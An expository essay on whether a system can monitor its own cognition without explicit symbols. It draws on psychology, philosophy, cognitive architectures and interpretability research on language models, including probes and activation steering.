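# Can a System Monitor Its Own Thinking Without Explicit Symbols?

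## What metacognition, neural representations and symbols are

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own cognition. A student uses it when she notices that she hasn't absorbed a page and rereads it, as does a quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer comes to mind, trusting that it will. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people since the 1960s, and later in monkeys, rats and pigeons. Computer scientists have tried to build it into programs, and researchers now ask whether large language models, the neural networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, have any metacognitive ability.

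Views differ on what a system needs to monitor its own thinking. One view is that it needs explicit structures, such as symbols or sentences, that describe its thinking and that it can inspect. The other is that monitoring can operate directly on activity patterns that no person can read, spread across many neurons or artificial units.

The two sides often argue about different things, partly because they define metacognition differently. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, work in the tradition of cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose computer models of the human mind. They propose that metacognition involves reasoning over explicit representations, held in working memory, of what the agent can do and how it does it. If that is a definition, it rules out metacognition without explicit representations.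 Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, require only that a control process use a representation of some property of a cognitive process, and they think most animals meet this requirement. No experiment could decide between these positions until both sides agreed on what counts as metacognition.

A second confusion is between whether people can read a system's internal states and whether the system's own later processing can use them. A network may be able to use states that engineers cannot interpret. Even when engineers can decode a confidence value from those states, the network's later processing may still be unable to use it.

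### Monitoring and control

The child psychologist John Flavell coined "metacognition" in the 1970s, on the model of "metalanguage", a language for talking about language. In his 1979 article on cognitive monitoring, he used the word for a person's knowledge of, and thinking about, mental activities such as remembering, attending and solving problems, with the emphasis on knowledge. The scheme that researchers now cite most often, from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), gives equal weight to regulation.

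In Nelson and Narens's scheme, an object-level does the task and a meta-level monitors and controls the object-level. (Other writers call these first-order and second-order processing.) The meta-level contains a model of the object-level that changes as the work goes on, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Information flows both ways between them, as in a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, in that information from the object-level updates the model. Control is like speaking, in that information from the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object-level is doing. A mechanism that monitored without controlling would not fit the scheme. Nor would two department heads discussing each other's departments, because neither is above the other.

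Suppose a woman runs into a former colleague and cannot recall his name. Her search through memory is the object-level process. She has found nothing, but she has a strong sense that she knows the name. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and it is an example of monitoring. Because of the feeling she keeps trying, perhaps by running through the alphabet for a first letter, which is an example of control. In Nelson and Narens's account, she keeps searching as long as the feeling stays above some threshold and she is willing to take the time. Consistent with this, people search longer before giving up when their feeling of knowing is stronger.

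In 1965, the psychologist Joseph Hart studied the feeling of knowing and found that people who could not recall the answer to a general-knowledge question could still judge, better than chance, whether they would recognise it later. They must therefore have had some information about the memory even though they could not retrieve its content.

The quality of that information varies a great deal. In their first experiments, Nelson and Narens found that people's feelings of knowing were very consistent but predicted almost nothing. They traced the problem to poor learning. Among people who had studied each item only once, the feeling pointed in the right direction for 63%, which could be due to chance. Among people who had studied each item until they could recall it, and who took the test three weeks later, the figure was 86%. Poor monitoring still has consequences, because people act on it.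 When Nelson and a colleague told students to keep studying until they were certain of full marks, the students stopped early and recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, and what people say about themselves as data that a theory has to explain. The same caution applies to a machine that produces sentences about itself.

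The scheme does not specify the format of the meta-level's model, which could be a set of sentences or a pattern of neural firing. Both sides of the dispute can therefore legitimately cite Nelson and Narens.

The scheme can also become too broad. As Shea and colleagues point out, if any process that receives information from another process and influences it is metacognitive, then all cognitive control is metacognitive. They therefore require that the control process use a representation *of the cognitive process*. A person who switches tasks because the other task pays better is using a representation of value, which is a fact about the world, whereas a person who switches because two incompatible responses have come to mind at once is using a fact about her own processing. A representation about another representation, such as "my memory of this is weak", is a metarepresentation.

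Work on language models uses the word even more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their review of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Some papers use the word for an ability to judge one's own competence from internal states, and others for little more than a model reviewing and revising its answer. The textbook chapter on the subject in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore examines, for every finding, exactly what the model monitors, how researchers know, and whether the result changes what the model does next.

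### One fact in three formats

Take the fact that the woman's memory of the name is weak, and put its strength at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system could store this as a sentence, "my memory of this name is weak". It could store it as a single labelled number, *memory strength = 0.2*. Or it could hold the fact in the activity of four units, none of which is about memory strength in particular:

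(0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6)

Multiplying the four units' values by the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adding the results gives 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, the strength of the memory, though no single unit has that value. The same units can carry other facts at the same time. With a weight of one half on each, the sum is 0.8, which might be how familiar the man's face is. If the memory strengthens to 0.6 while the face stays just as familiar, the pattern becomes (0.6, 0.0, 0.5, 0.5), which changes every unit but leaves the second sum at 0.8.

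In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. One attraction of the distributed kind is that learning generalizes automatically. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do, because the patterns for the two animals overlap. A drawback is that two things that use the same units are hard to represent at once. To represent "chimpanzees like onions", the network needs separate groups of units for the one who likes and the thing liked. It would need to keep the parts of "my memory of this name is weak" separate in the same way.

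An explicit representation is a separate state that stands for something and that many processes can use. The labelled number is one. The four-unit pattern alone does not explicitly represent memory strength, because any process that used the value would first have to compute it. If a fifth unit computed the weighted sum and sent it to the memory search, to speech and to the decision whether to ask someone, the network would have an explicit representation of memory strength, though it would still be nothing like a word.

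A symbol is also explicit, discrete and reusable, and it combines with other symbols according to rules. A system with the right rules can use the sentence about the name to build "my memory of that face is weak" or "if my memory of a name is weak, ask". It cannot build these from the number 0.2 alone. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, gives the classic account of symbols. It defines them as physical patterns that occur as parts of larger structures called expressions. A symbol system also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates one of the system's own processes and the system can carry out that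 process. Newell and Simon also required a full symbol system to have expressions that designate every process it can perform, so it can refer to its own workings from the outset.

Hinton and colleagues warned against treating "distributed" and "symbolic" as opposites. They regarded distributed patterns as one way of implementing symbolic schemes in a network, though they added that such schemes may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. So finding that a brain or a network uses distributed codes is not by itself evidence against symbols. To tell whether it uses symbols, one would have to know whether the patterns behave as symbols do.

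### Four claims about what monitoring needs

Much of the argument becomes easier to follow once one separates four things that people have said monitoring requires:

1. Information about the system's processing that something could recover from its state.
2. A separate state that represents that processing.
3. A symbol.
4. Something that people can read.

An example from Shea and colleagues shows the difference between recoverable information and a representation. A population of neurons in the visual cortex may represent the length of a line by its average firing rate. The variation in firing rates across those neurons then carries information about how reliable the estimate is. That information is present whether or not anything responds to it, but Shea and colleagues call it a metacognitive representation only if the brain uses it, for instance to give an unreliable estimate less influence.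 Their example leaves open whether such use requires a further state, separate from the firing it summarizes. Someone who fully accepts the second claim would say that it does.

The fifth unit in the worked example is a separate state that many processes can use, but it is not a symbol because it has no parts to recombine.

Readability depends on the people looking at a system, so it is independent of the other three properties, which concern the system itself. Newell and Simon wrote that their notion of a symbol "is not restricted to human symbol systems". If someone scrambles a program's labels, the program still manipulates symbols, even though no reader could say what any of them stands for. Conversely, a researcher who knows the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 can read memory strength off the four units even if nothing in the network ever uses it. The information must be there for the researcher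 to recover, but reading it doesn't show that the system has a separate state for it or that such a state is a symbol. Hinton and colleagues wrote that local codes are convenient because a dedicated unit is a "handle" that makes it easier for the theorist who built the network to know what its parts stand for. They added that the sense of understanding this gives can be an illusion.

### Inside a language model

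A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, several dozen in the larger models. At each layer, the model computes something from the list at the current position and those at earlier positions, then adds the result to the current list. This list, called the activation vector or hidden state, corresponds to the four units above but has thousands of entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and begins again. The model's weights are the connection strengths set by training, which stay fixed while the model is in use.

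A direction is a weighted combination of the entries, such as 1, −1, 1, −1 in the example. Researchers rarely know the useful directions in advance, so they train probes. They run the model on many inputs with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, and fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If a probe works, the information can be recovered from the activations, but it may not affect what the model does next. One family of directions, the J-space, is linked to words that the model is disposed to produce.

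To find out whether a direction matters, researchers can change the activations and watch the output. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give a typical recipe. They ask a model to say something about a noun, such as "sushi" or "justice", and record the activation vector at that word. They subtract the average vector over all the nouns on their list and, for most models, scale what remains to length one. The result, *v*, is a direction associated with the concept. While the model is working on some other text, they add a multiple of it to the activation vector *h*:

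*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. In the four-unit example, adding 0.1 times (1, −1, 1, −1) raised memory strength from 0.2 to 0.6. In a language model, a push along the sushi direction tends to turn the text towards sushi. Such a result shows that the state affects behaviour, which a probe cannot show. As Singh and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model has introspective access to the state.

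### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues, whose experiments cast doubt on several reports of introspection in language models, argue that a test for it must meet two conditions.

One requirement is privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on its internal states for information that the input alone could not supply. Suppose a model is asked to multiply two twenty-digit numbers and says it will probably get the product wrong. Anyone who saw the question could have said the same, so the report is not evidence that the model examined its own internal states, even if it is correct.

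The other condition is second-order computation, meaning that metarepresentations (states about the task-related states) must produce the report. Privileged access does not guarantee this. A language model uses hidden states for everything it does, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input. A model that labels a film review as hostile computes the label from its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to that between two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

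Their main illustration is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activation vector passes a threshold. In the four-unit example, the size (the square root of the sum of the squares) is normally about 0.9, and adding the full direction (1, −1, 1, −1) raises it to about 2.3. A rule with a threshold of 2 would detect every push of that strength, using information that no observer of the input has, and its report would be true each time. But the rule checks only the vector's size, so it would also respond to an odd input that happened to produce a large vector, and it would miss tampering that left the size unchanged. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a rule from a real monitor, since both would print the same words on the same occasions.

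Singh and colleagues list what would count as better evidence. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it as information about how the model is working, for example to hedge an answer or change course. Researchers should also be able to separate the supposed content from the cue by testing large vectors without tampering and tampering without large vectors. Singh and colleagues concede they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They are also looking for introspection in a strong sense, a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, which is a weaker standard and easier for a machine to meet.

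Second-order computation belongs with the second of the four claims. A model could satisfy both conditions without symbols, and with states that nobody could read. Singh and colleagues also require that later processing use the state. This brings them close to Shea and colleagues, who consider the spread of firing rates metacognitive once the brain uses it to weigh its own estimates. The tripwire fails by that standard too if it only prints a sentence. If it also made the model distrust its answers whenever it was triggered, Shea and colleagues would have some reason to call it crude metacognition. Singh and colleagues would still want to know whether it was tracking the tampering or only the size of the vector.

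## The argument that reflection needs explicit structures

Singh and colleagues ask for states about a model's own processing, but they leave the format of those states open. An older argument in philosophy and computer science holds that the format matters, and that patterns spread over shared units cannot be enough:

1. To reflect on one of its own states, a process must take that state as its object.
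2. To do so, it needs an item standing for the state, which it can pick out again later, compare with other items and combine with them.
3. Distributed codes superposed on the same units contain no such items.
4. Reflection therefore needs something more than distributed codes.

The conclusion leaves open what else reflection requires. Candidates in the literature range from formal descriptions of a program's state to English sentences, and an argument for one may give little support to another.

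### A program that inspects its own running

Smith's (1982) doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, gives the most exact account of what it means for a process to take its own state as an object. Smith asked how a program could reason about its own reasoning in a way that changed what it did next. He began from the "knowledge representation hypothesis", an assumption he attributed to most AI researchers of the time. It holds that a system that knows something must contain a language-like structure that represents what it knows and helps cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge. The "reflection hypothesis" adds that if a program can reason about the world by manipulating representations of the world, it could reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations and structures.

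Smith denied that a program is close to reflection just because it is made of symbols. The interpreter, the component that reads and carries out the instructions, has access to those symbols, but the program as a whole need not. Ordinary software consists entirely of symbols, yet Smith could think of nothing with less self-knowledge. Symbols are therefore not sufficient for reflection, whether or not they are necessary.

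Suppose a program is about to compute 2 + *x* and print the result. The interpreter relies on the environment, which records what each name stands for, say *x* = 3, and the continuation, which records what remains to be done after the addition, in this case printing the sum. An ordinary program can't refer to either one. Smith designed a version of the language LISP, called 3-LISP, in which a program can call a "reflective" procedure. This procedure receives, as ordinary data, structures that describe the environment and the continuation as they stood just before the call. It can read these structures and change them, for example to cancel the printing. If it changes the 3 to a 4, the interpreter resumes with the new value and the program prints 6 instead of 5. A reflective procedure also runs on an interpreter, so another reflective procedure can inspect it, and so on to any depth. Smith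 defined the language as an infinite tower of such processes and showed that a finite machine could implement it.

Smith insisted that a system's description of itself must be causally linked to the system. Any general-purpose computer can hold a complete model of itself in memory without the model affecting what it does. He gave the example of a canoeist who capsizes and works out that he should have leaned downstream when leaving the eddy. To work this out, the canoeist has to remember what he was doing just before he fell in, and the insight is useless unless it changes how he leans next time. Information has to pass from the activity to the reflection, and effects have to pass back. These are Nelson and Narens's monitoring and control, which Smith reached from the design of programming languages. He added that writing a self-model in a language without this link cannot create it, because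 the link has to be part of the language's basic operations.

Even 3-LISP cannot fully inspect itself. Environments and continuations belong to one theory of how LISP works, and under another theory the program would have different objects to inspect. The process can also inspect only what it was doing a moment earlier, and the inspection relies on a new background that is not itself inspected.

Smith did not claim that reflection requires representations. He saw no reason to believe that all knowing is representational, and doubted that anyone could even build a knower that way, but he adopted the hypothesis because he thought it deserved study. He also observed that nobody had proved that a system with strong powers of self-reference must consist of representations. 3-LISP shows that explicit descriptions with the right causal connections are enough for one precisely defined kind of reflection,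 but not that they are necessary.

### Parts that can recombine

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known case for combinable items in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, their 1988 critique of neural networks. Their subject was thinking in general, which includes thinking about one's own thoughts. They agreed with the network modellers, then known as connectionists, that thinking involves representations, but disagreed about how those representations relate to one another. In what Fodor and Pylyshyn called a Classical system, a complex representation has parts that are themselves representations, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The system's processes also respond to that arrangement.

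They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The rule works for any P and Q, however long, because a token of "A&B" literally contains a token of "A". The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Nothing inside the first node means A. The labels only help people read the diagram, and the network would behave the same way if they were swapped. To infer C from "C and D", the network would need another pair of nodes and another connection.

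Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for Classical systems was that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. If the woman who cannot recall her former colleague's name can think that she remembers his face better than his name, she can also think that she remembers his name better than his face, even though that is false. A Classical system has both abilities because it builds both thoughts from the same parts. A network with a separate node for each thought could have one ability without the other.

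This is a reason to posit recombinable parts wherever a system's thoughts about itself are systematic in this way. A creature that could register only "unsure" and "sure" would have very little to recombine. We need experiments to find out how systematic such thoughts are in a given animal or machine.

### Structure in a pattern without separate parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that having many parts does not give a distributed pattern the structure that a single node lacks. A representation has constituents only if its parts are also representations. The parts of a distributed pattern are units, and a unit usually represents nothing by itself. A pattern over a thousand units may therefore have no more representational structure than one node.

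That is correct about distributed patterns in general, but some of them do carry structure. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gave a general method for building such patterns, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler, and represents both roles and fillers as lists of numbers. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. It then represents the whole structure by adding the results for all the pairs together on the same units.

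A small case shows how this works. Let the role "what I remember well" be (1, 1) and the role "what I remember badly" be (1, −1). Let the man's face be (1, 3) and his name (2, 1). Binding the face to "well" gives (1, 1, 3, 3), and binding the name to "badly" gives (2, −2, 1, −1). The sum represents the thought that the woman remembers the face well and the name badly:

(3, −1, 4, 2)

No unit or group of units represents the face alone, but we can still recover the parts. Half the difference between the first two numbers is 2, and half the difference between the last two is 1. This gives (2, 1), which represents the name, the thing remembered badly. Taking half the sum of each pair gives (1, 3), which represents the face.

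The network can also operate on the structure without taking it apart. If it reverses the signs of the second and fourth numbers, the pattern becomes (3, 1, 4, −2), which represents the opposite thought, that she remembers the name well and the face badly. The same operation swaps the two roles no matter what fills them, just as the rule on the tape works for any P and Q.

Superposed codes can therefore contain items of the required sort, contrary to the argument's premise. Four units can hold two bound items at once, and later processing with the right weights can pick out, compare and exchange them. The arithmetic does not show that any brain or trained network uses such a code, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism would still apply to a code that is not organised this way.

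Fodor (1997) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. He and his allies held that the parts of a Classical expression can act as causes because they are physically present whenever the expression is, whereas the face in (3, −1, 4, 2) is only something one could compute from the numbers. *Systematicity redux* presents the wider challenge as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematic thought or explain it by implementing a language of thought, and so offer no alternative to one.

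The dilemma matters a good deal to anyone who wants networks to replace symbols in the theory of mind, but less to someone asking whether a system can monitor itself through states that people cannot read, since a language of thought implemented in superposed patterns might be unreadable too. The sign reversal depends on how the pattern encodes the roles, so the encoded structure seems to have causal effects even though its parts are not stored side by side.

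### Knowledge that the system cannot yet use

Studies of children provide evidence for a step from usable skill to explicit knowledge. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith found that children often keep changing how they understand a task after they can do it well, and sometimes get worse at it for a while. She called the underlying process "representational redescription". Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, distinguishes three formats in which the same knowledge can exist.

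At the implicit level, known as level I, knowledge is part of a procedure and can be used only to run that procedure. French uses the same word for "a" and "one", so *un mouchoir* can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A young child uses *un* correctly in both cases but may not have noticed that the two uses are related.

At level E1, other processes can use the knowledge, but the child cannot yet put it into words. She has implicitly compared the two uses and begins to mark the difference, saying *un de mouchoir* when she means exactly one. Adult French has no such phrase. Karmiloff-Smith took the mistake as a sign of reorganisation because it appears after a period of correct speech.

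At the last level, E2/3, the knowledge can become conscious and the child may be able to state it. The extra *de* disappears, so her speech sounds as it did at the beginning, but Karmiloff-Smith held that it now rests on "qualitatively different representations". The child can also now plan how she refers to things across a whole stretch of talk.

Learning a piece of music follows a similar course. A beginner who has just mastered a piece can play it through, perhaps louder or softer throughout. Later she can start in the middle, change the emphasis of a phrase and improvise. Karmiloff-Smith thought that success triggers redescription, whereas most theories of learning emphasize failure. She also thought that the earlier formats survive alongside the new ones. The cycle repeats separately for each skill, whatever the learner's age.

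In the French example, correct performance looks the same at the implicit level and at the last level, so performance alone cannot show whether a system has any access to what it knows. At level E1, the child has explicit knowledge that she cannot verbalise, so the theory that did most to make redescription famous does not equate explicit knowledge with knowledge that can be put into words.

Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied the theory to neural networks in "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993). They argued that a trained network's knowledge of a task is so interwoven in its connections that the network cannot use one part without the others. What the network has learned is "not yet knowledge to the system", a phrase of theirs that Dennett quotes in *Learning and Labeling* (1993). The network stops learning at the point where a child starts to redescribe. As a possible remedy,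 they suggested copying a trained network and removing the least relevant units from the copy. The original would keep the skill, and the smaller copy would be easier to manipulate.

One of the networks they had in mind was James McClelland's simulation of how children judge a balance scale, first by the number of weights on each side and later also by their distance from the centre. Nearly three decades later, in *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) conceded that it "seems correct" that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. By then his laboratory had built networks that re-represent other networks, but the researcher still had to start the process, whereas children start it themselves.

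The concession is too narrow to support the argument. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the term "implicit" to a network's know-how, which is stored in its connections. Much metacognition instead concerns the current state of a process, such as how far a search through memory has got or how strongly two answers are competing. In a network, the activations carry that information, and later units receive them as input. A network might therefore be able to register that its present answer is weakly supported, even with no access to the rule its connections embody. People are often in the same position. The woman can tell that she has not recalled this name, though she has no idea how her memory finds names.

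### Whether children build new representations at all

Redescription is also only one way to explain what children do. In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a commentary on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, Abrahamsen (1993) explained the same behaviour by adding flexible processes and leaving the old representations unchanged.

Abrahamsen's example is an imaginary child, Paloma, who can draw a person by following a fixed routine. Asked to draw a man who does not exist, Paloma leaves off a leg. Karmiloff-Smith's account is that Paloma has redescribed the routine so that its parts are now explicit. Abrahamsen's is that Paloma already had concepts of legs and arms, and has gained a process that uses the concept LEG to find the matching part of the routine and delete it. When Paloma later swaps an arm and a leg, Abrahamsen's account is that she has gained a further process, which rearranges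 concepts before applying them. Abrahamsen thought it simpler to add general-purpose processes than a new set of representations for every skill. One difficulty she acknowledged is that general processes should improve many skills at once, while Karmiloff-Smith's levels arrive skill by skill. But she noticed that the levels came at similar ages in several skills (about three to four, five, and six to seven), which suggested to her that the timetables were not wholly separate.

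This rival account damages the argument less than it might seem to, because Paloma's new processes still need LEG as an item they can select and apply. Abrahamsen therefore relies on explicit representations too, but she denies that the system must make a new description of its own procedure. A creature could gain control over its own routines with concepts it had acquired for thinking about bodies.

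Abrahamsen also doubted that pruning a copied network would do what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith hoped. A simple network blends the steps of a procedure together, and removing units might not separate them. Her evidence also suggested that children copy something smaller than a network. Six-year-olds asked to build a doll family for the word "grandmother" often chose a child and a grey-haired woman, as if they had taken their idea of a mother and made her older. In a network, that would correspond to one pass of activity.

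Brook tested some of these ideas with networks that add units as they learn, building a hierarchy of representations. The networks reproduced some features of how children understand French articles. A second set, trained to count, transferred some of its learning to related tasks. But a further study with artificial grammars suggested that such transfer depended on the tasks looking alike, which makes it much more limited than the free reuse that redescription is supposed to allow.

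### Labels and sentences

Dennett agreed that people can do something with their knowledge that a trained network cannot, but he objected to the usual explanation. When asked what would make implicit knowledge explicit, theorists answer "symbols!" He called this answer "well nigh tautological", since knowledge obviously becomes explicit when a system expresses it in an explicit medium. The hard part is to explain where the medium comes from and how the system learns to use it.

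Dennett's own suggestion starts with a mother who says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child repeats the words to herself, near the stove and at other times, with little idea of what they mean. As the sounds become familiar, they become distinct objects in her memory that she can store, recall and examine later, as scientists study a high-speed photograph at their leisure. Eventually she drops the sound and keeps the label, and Dennett thinks a concept is roughly a label of this kind.

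He explained what makes a good label by imagining a search for a key through thousands of shoeboxes. A tick on each box works well, but a dent in the corner doesn't, because the box might already have had one. Any label will do if it is easy to recognise and unlikely to occur by accident. The example illustrates why reflection is said to need items that a process can pick out again. A pattern of activity that shifts with every change of context would, like the dent, be an unreliable label.

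Dennett thought that a polar bear has plenty of practical knowledge of snow but cannot consider snow in general, because it has never had the training in labels that language provides. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought he had the order backwards. In their view, people can master language because they can redescribe what they know, and some animals without language may also be able to do this. Dennett presented his account as a set of testable hunches, and allowed that evolution may have given people some innate tendency to label. Even if he is right, his reasoning supports only the need for discrete, reusable markers. It leaves open whether they need to form sentences, since a label as simple as a tick on a shoebox has no grammar.

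Bermúdez argued in 2003 that thinking about thoughts, which he called "intentional ascent", requires the ability to think about words. Suppose the woman asks herself whether she has good grounds for believing that the man is called Martin. She must hold the belief in mind in a form that displays its structure, because whether one thought supports another depends on the structure of both. According to Bermúdez, only a sentence of a public language can display a thought in this way, and she holds the sentence in mind through inner speech. Unconscious symbols would not help her, much as Smith's ordinary program gains no self-knowledge from the symbols it consists of. Bermúdez concluded that creatures without language lack logical concepts such as "not", because using them involves thinking about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another. He accepted that these creatures have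 more primitive abilities that achieve some of the same results.

Critics have attacked the step from saying that reflection needs structure to saying that it needs sentences. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* rejects his account as psychologically unrealistic and argues that it either makes inner speech superfluous or describes it wrongly. An ambiguous sentence shows how this dilemma might arise. "I didn't come because I was tired" has two readings, and the words alone do not show which one the speaker is thinking. If she already knows, she has access to the structure of her thought without the sentence, and if she doesn't, the sentence has not revealed it.

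*In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* raises a different objection, that the argument may confuse thoughts with their vehicles, the physical or mental items that carry them. Every thought may need a vehicle, but thinking about a thought is not the same as thinking about its vehicle, just as thinking about Paris is not thinking about the word "Paris". The paper also considers a reading on which the argument confuses a thought's vehicle with whatever the thinker uses to hold the thought in mind. Sentences may be the most convenient tool for that but not the only one. A map, for instance, also lays out information in parts that a person can keep in view, compare and revise.

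Bermúdez's case is strongest for long chains of explicit reasoning, where people seem to lose their place without words or notes. This is evidence that words and notes help people with limited working memory, but it doesn't show that thoughts about thoughts are impossible in any other medium.

### Feeling unsure and weighing reasons

The argument's requirement that a system be able to *combine* its items doesn't hold for simpler forms of metacognition. To decide whether to keep searching for a name, a system needs only a measure of the memory's strength, which a single unit or a pattern over several could supply. The system may need to find that value again a second later, but it doesn't need to embed it in a larger thought. The philosopher Joëlle Proust has argued that feelings such as confidence are monitoring of this kind, while Peter Carruthers doubts that such monitoring amounts to metacognition.

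Reasoning about one's own reasons is more demanding. Smith gives the example of a program for repairing electronic circuits that should follow the rule "unless you have been told that the power supply is broken, assume that it works". The rule links the state of the power supply to the program's own information about it. A number for overall confidence cannot express this link, because it does not distinguish doubt about the power supply from doubt about anything else. To represent which of its beliefs rests on which evidence, a system needs some way of binding items to roles. Laird and colleagues want to add this kind of reasoning to the Common Model of Cognition.

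Comparisons such as "I am surer of the face than of the name" fall between the two. To make them, the system must track which degree of confidence belongs to which memory, but the four-number pattern above did a simple version of that without a sentence and without a separate unit for either memory.

Even if binding is necessary, the bound items may not need to be symbols. Symbols are discrete, and the argument gives no reason to require this except that discrete labels are easy to recognise. Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) separates language-like structure from digital coding. He argues that what is known about neurons rules out a language of thought that works like the code in a digital computer. He argues that the evidence instead fits a version in which the brain states involved in processes that support and draw on language mirror part of its structure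 but encode information in a non-digital form. If he is right, humans, the only species known to reason about its reasons, do so in a medium that has combinable parts but lacks the discrete inner symbols Fodor had in mind.

People use words when they reflect, and any account of reflection has to explain this. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) propose that symbols are primarily tools for communicating with others, and that people also use them to describe, justify and guide their own thinking, which takes place in patterns of neural activity. They cite brain-imaging studies in which people read single nouns. The activity for a concept was very similar whether the person saw an English word, a Portuguese word or a picture. Information about the length of the written word appeared about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word did and was no longer detectable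 by 300, while information about its meaning kept building up until about 450. Silver and Mitchell suggest that the brain may briefly use part of its code for the word to look up the concept. Recognising "hammer" is very different from examining one's grounds for a belief, so these studies cannot settle what reflection needs. They are consistent with the idea that words work like Dennett's labels, giving access to patterns that are not themselves made of words.

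## Machines built to monitor themselves, with symbols and without

Engineers have built machines that monitor themselves with explicit symbols and others that do so without them. Some programs record their reasoning in symbols and search the record for mistakes, while some neural networks judge another network's answers directly from its activity. Anything such a machine does must be possible with the parts it has, so these designs can test claims about what monitoring requires. They are much weaker evidence about how brains or language models work.

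### Reasoning about an impasse

The Common Model of Cognition, which Laird and colleagues want to extend, summarizes what several cognitive architectures have in common, chiefly Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. Its central part is a working memory that holds the agent's goals and its picture of the current situation. A procedural memory holds what to do in which circumstances. On every cycle, it selects one action based on the contents of working memory, and the action changes those contents. Perception, movement and long-term memory for facts exchange information with working memory through areas called buffers. Working memory contains relations between symbols, with numbers attached for details such as how recently the agent used an item.

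In the original model, working memory holds information only about the task. An agent answering a quiz question could hold the question there, but not the fact that its search for the answer had just failed. Laird and colleagues propose adding such facts so that the agent can reason about them with its existing abilities. Architectures such as MIDCA and Clarion put metacognition in separate modules above ordinary cognition. Laird and colleagues see no need for separate modules, because on their account thinking about one's own thinking differs from other thinking only in its subject.

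They propose three additions. Process-state buffers would hold information about each module, such as whether a memory search succeeded, how certain the result is, or what letter the answer begins with. Episodic memory would record what working memory contained at earlier moments. A robot told to put leftovers away more efficiently could replay that record, find that it kept closing and reopening the refrigerator door, and learn not to. Hypothetical states would represent situations that are not real. The agent has to be able to apply its usual knowledge to them, but they also need a mark so the agent doesn't confuse them with the present.

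Laird and colleagues use chess to show how the parts work together in Soar and Sigma:

1. The agent has run out of memorised opening moves. Several moves are possible, and procedural memory does not return a single definite action.
2. The architecture responds to this impasse by adding a structure called a substate to working memory. The substate describes the reason for the impasse.
3. Within the substate, the agent makes internal copies of the position and tries a different move on each. Its ordinary knowledge of chess applies to the copies.
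4. The agent compares the resulting positions and chooses a move. The choice resolves the impasse, and the metareasoning ends.

The agent's learning mechanisms can store the result, and as such results build up, it reaches fewer impasses.

Most of the processing in this example is about chess. The metacognitive part is the description of the impasse, which records that procedural memory has failed to choose a move and why. A network could represent much the same information through how closely two moves compete. The explicit structure contributes more in the later steps, where the agent has to keep several imagined boards distinct from each other and from the real one.

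Another of their examples depends more heavily on facts about memory. An agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe", and a process-state buffer marks the word as uncommon. The agent searches its episodic memory for a time when "tripe" was the answer and finds none, but the buffer indicates that the word is very familiar. The agent infers that an uncommon word would be so familiar only if it had already been an answer, so it discards "tripe". This inference requires the agent to keep familiarity and rarity separate and to know what each usually means.

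Even this agent cannot inspect everything it knows, because the proposal allows reasoning only about the contents of working memory. The rules in procedural memory stay hidden from the agent that follows them, much as a network's connections are hidden from the network. Laird and colleagues accept this limit because it keeps processing efficient and fits what is known about human memory. They offer a framework rather than an experiment, but existing systems already implement parts of it. Soar has both substates and a separate episodic memory. ACT-R has no built-in mechanism for hypothetical states, so its programmers reserve places in working memory for them by convention.

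### Learning from a trace of one's own mistakes

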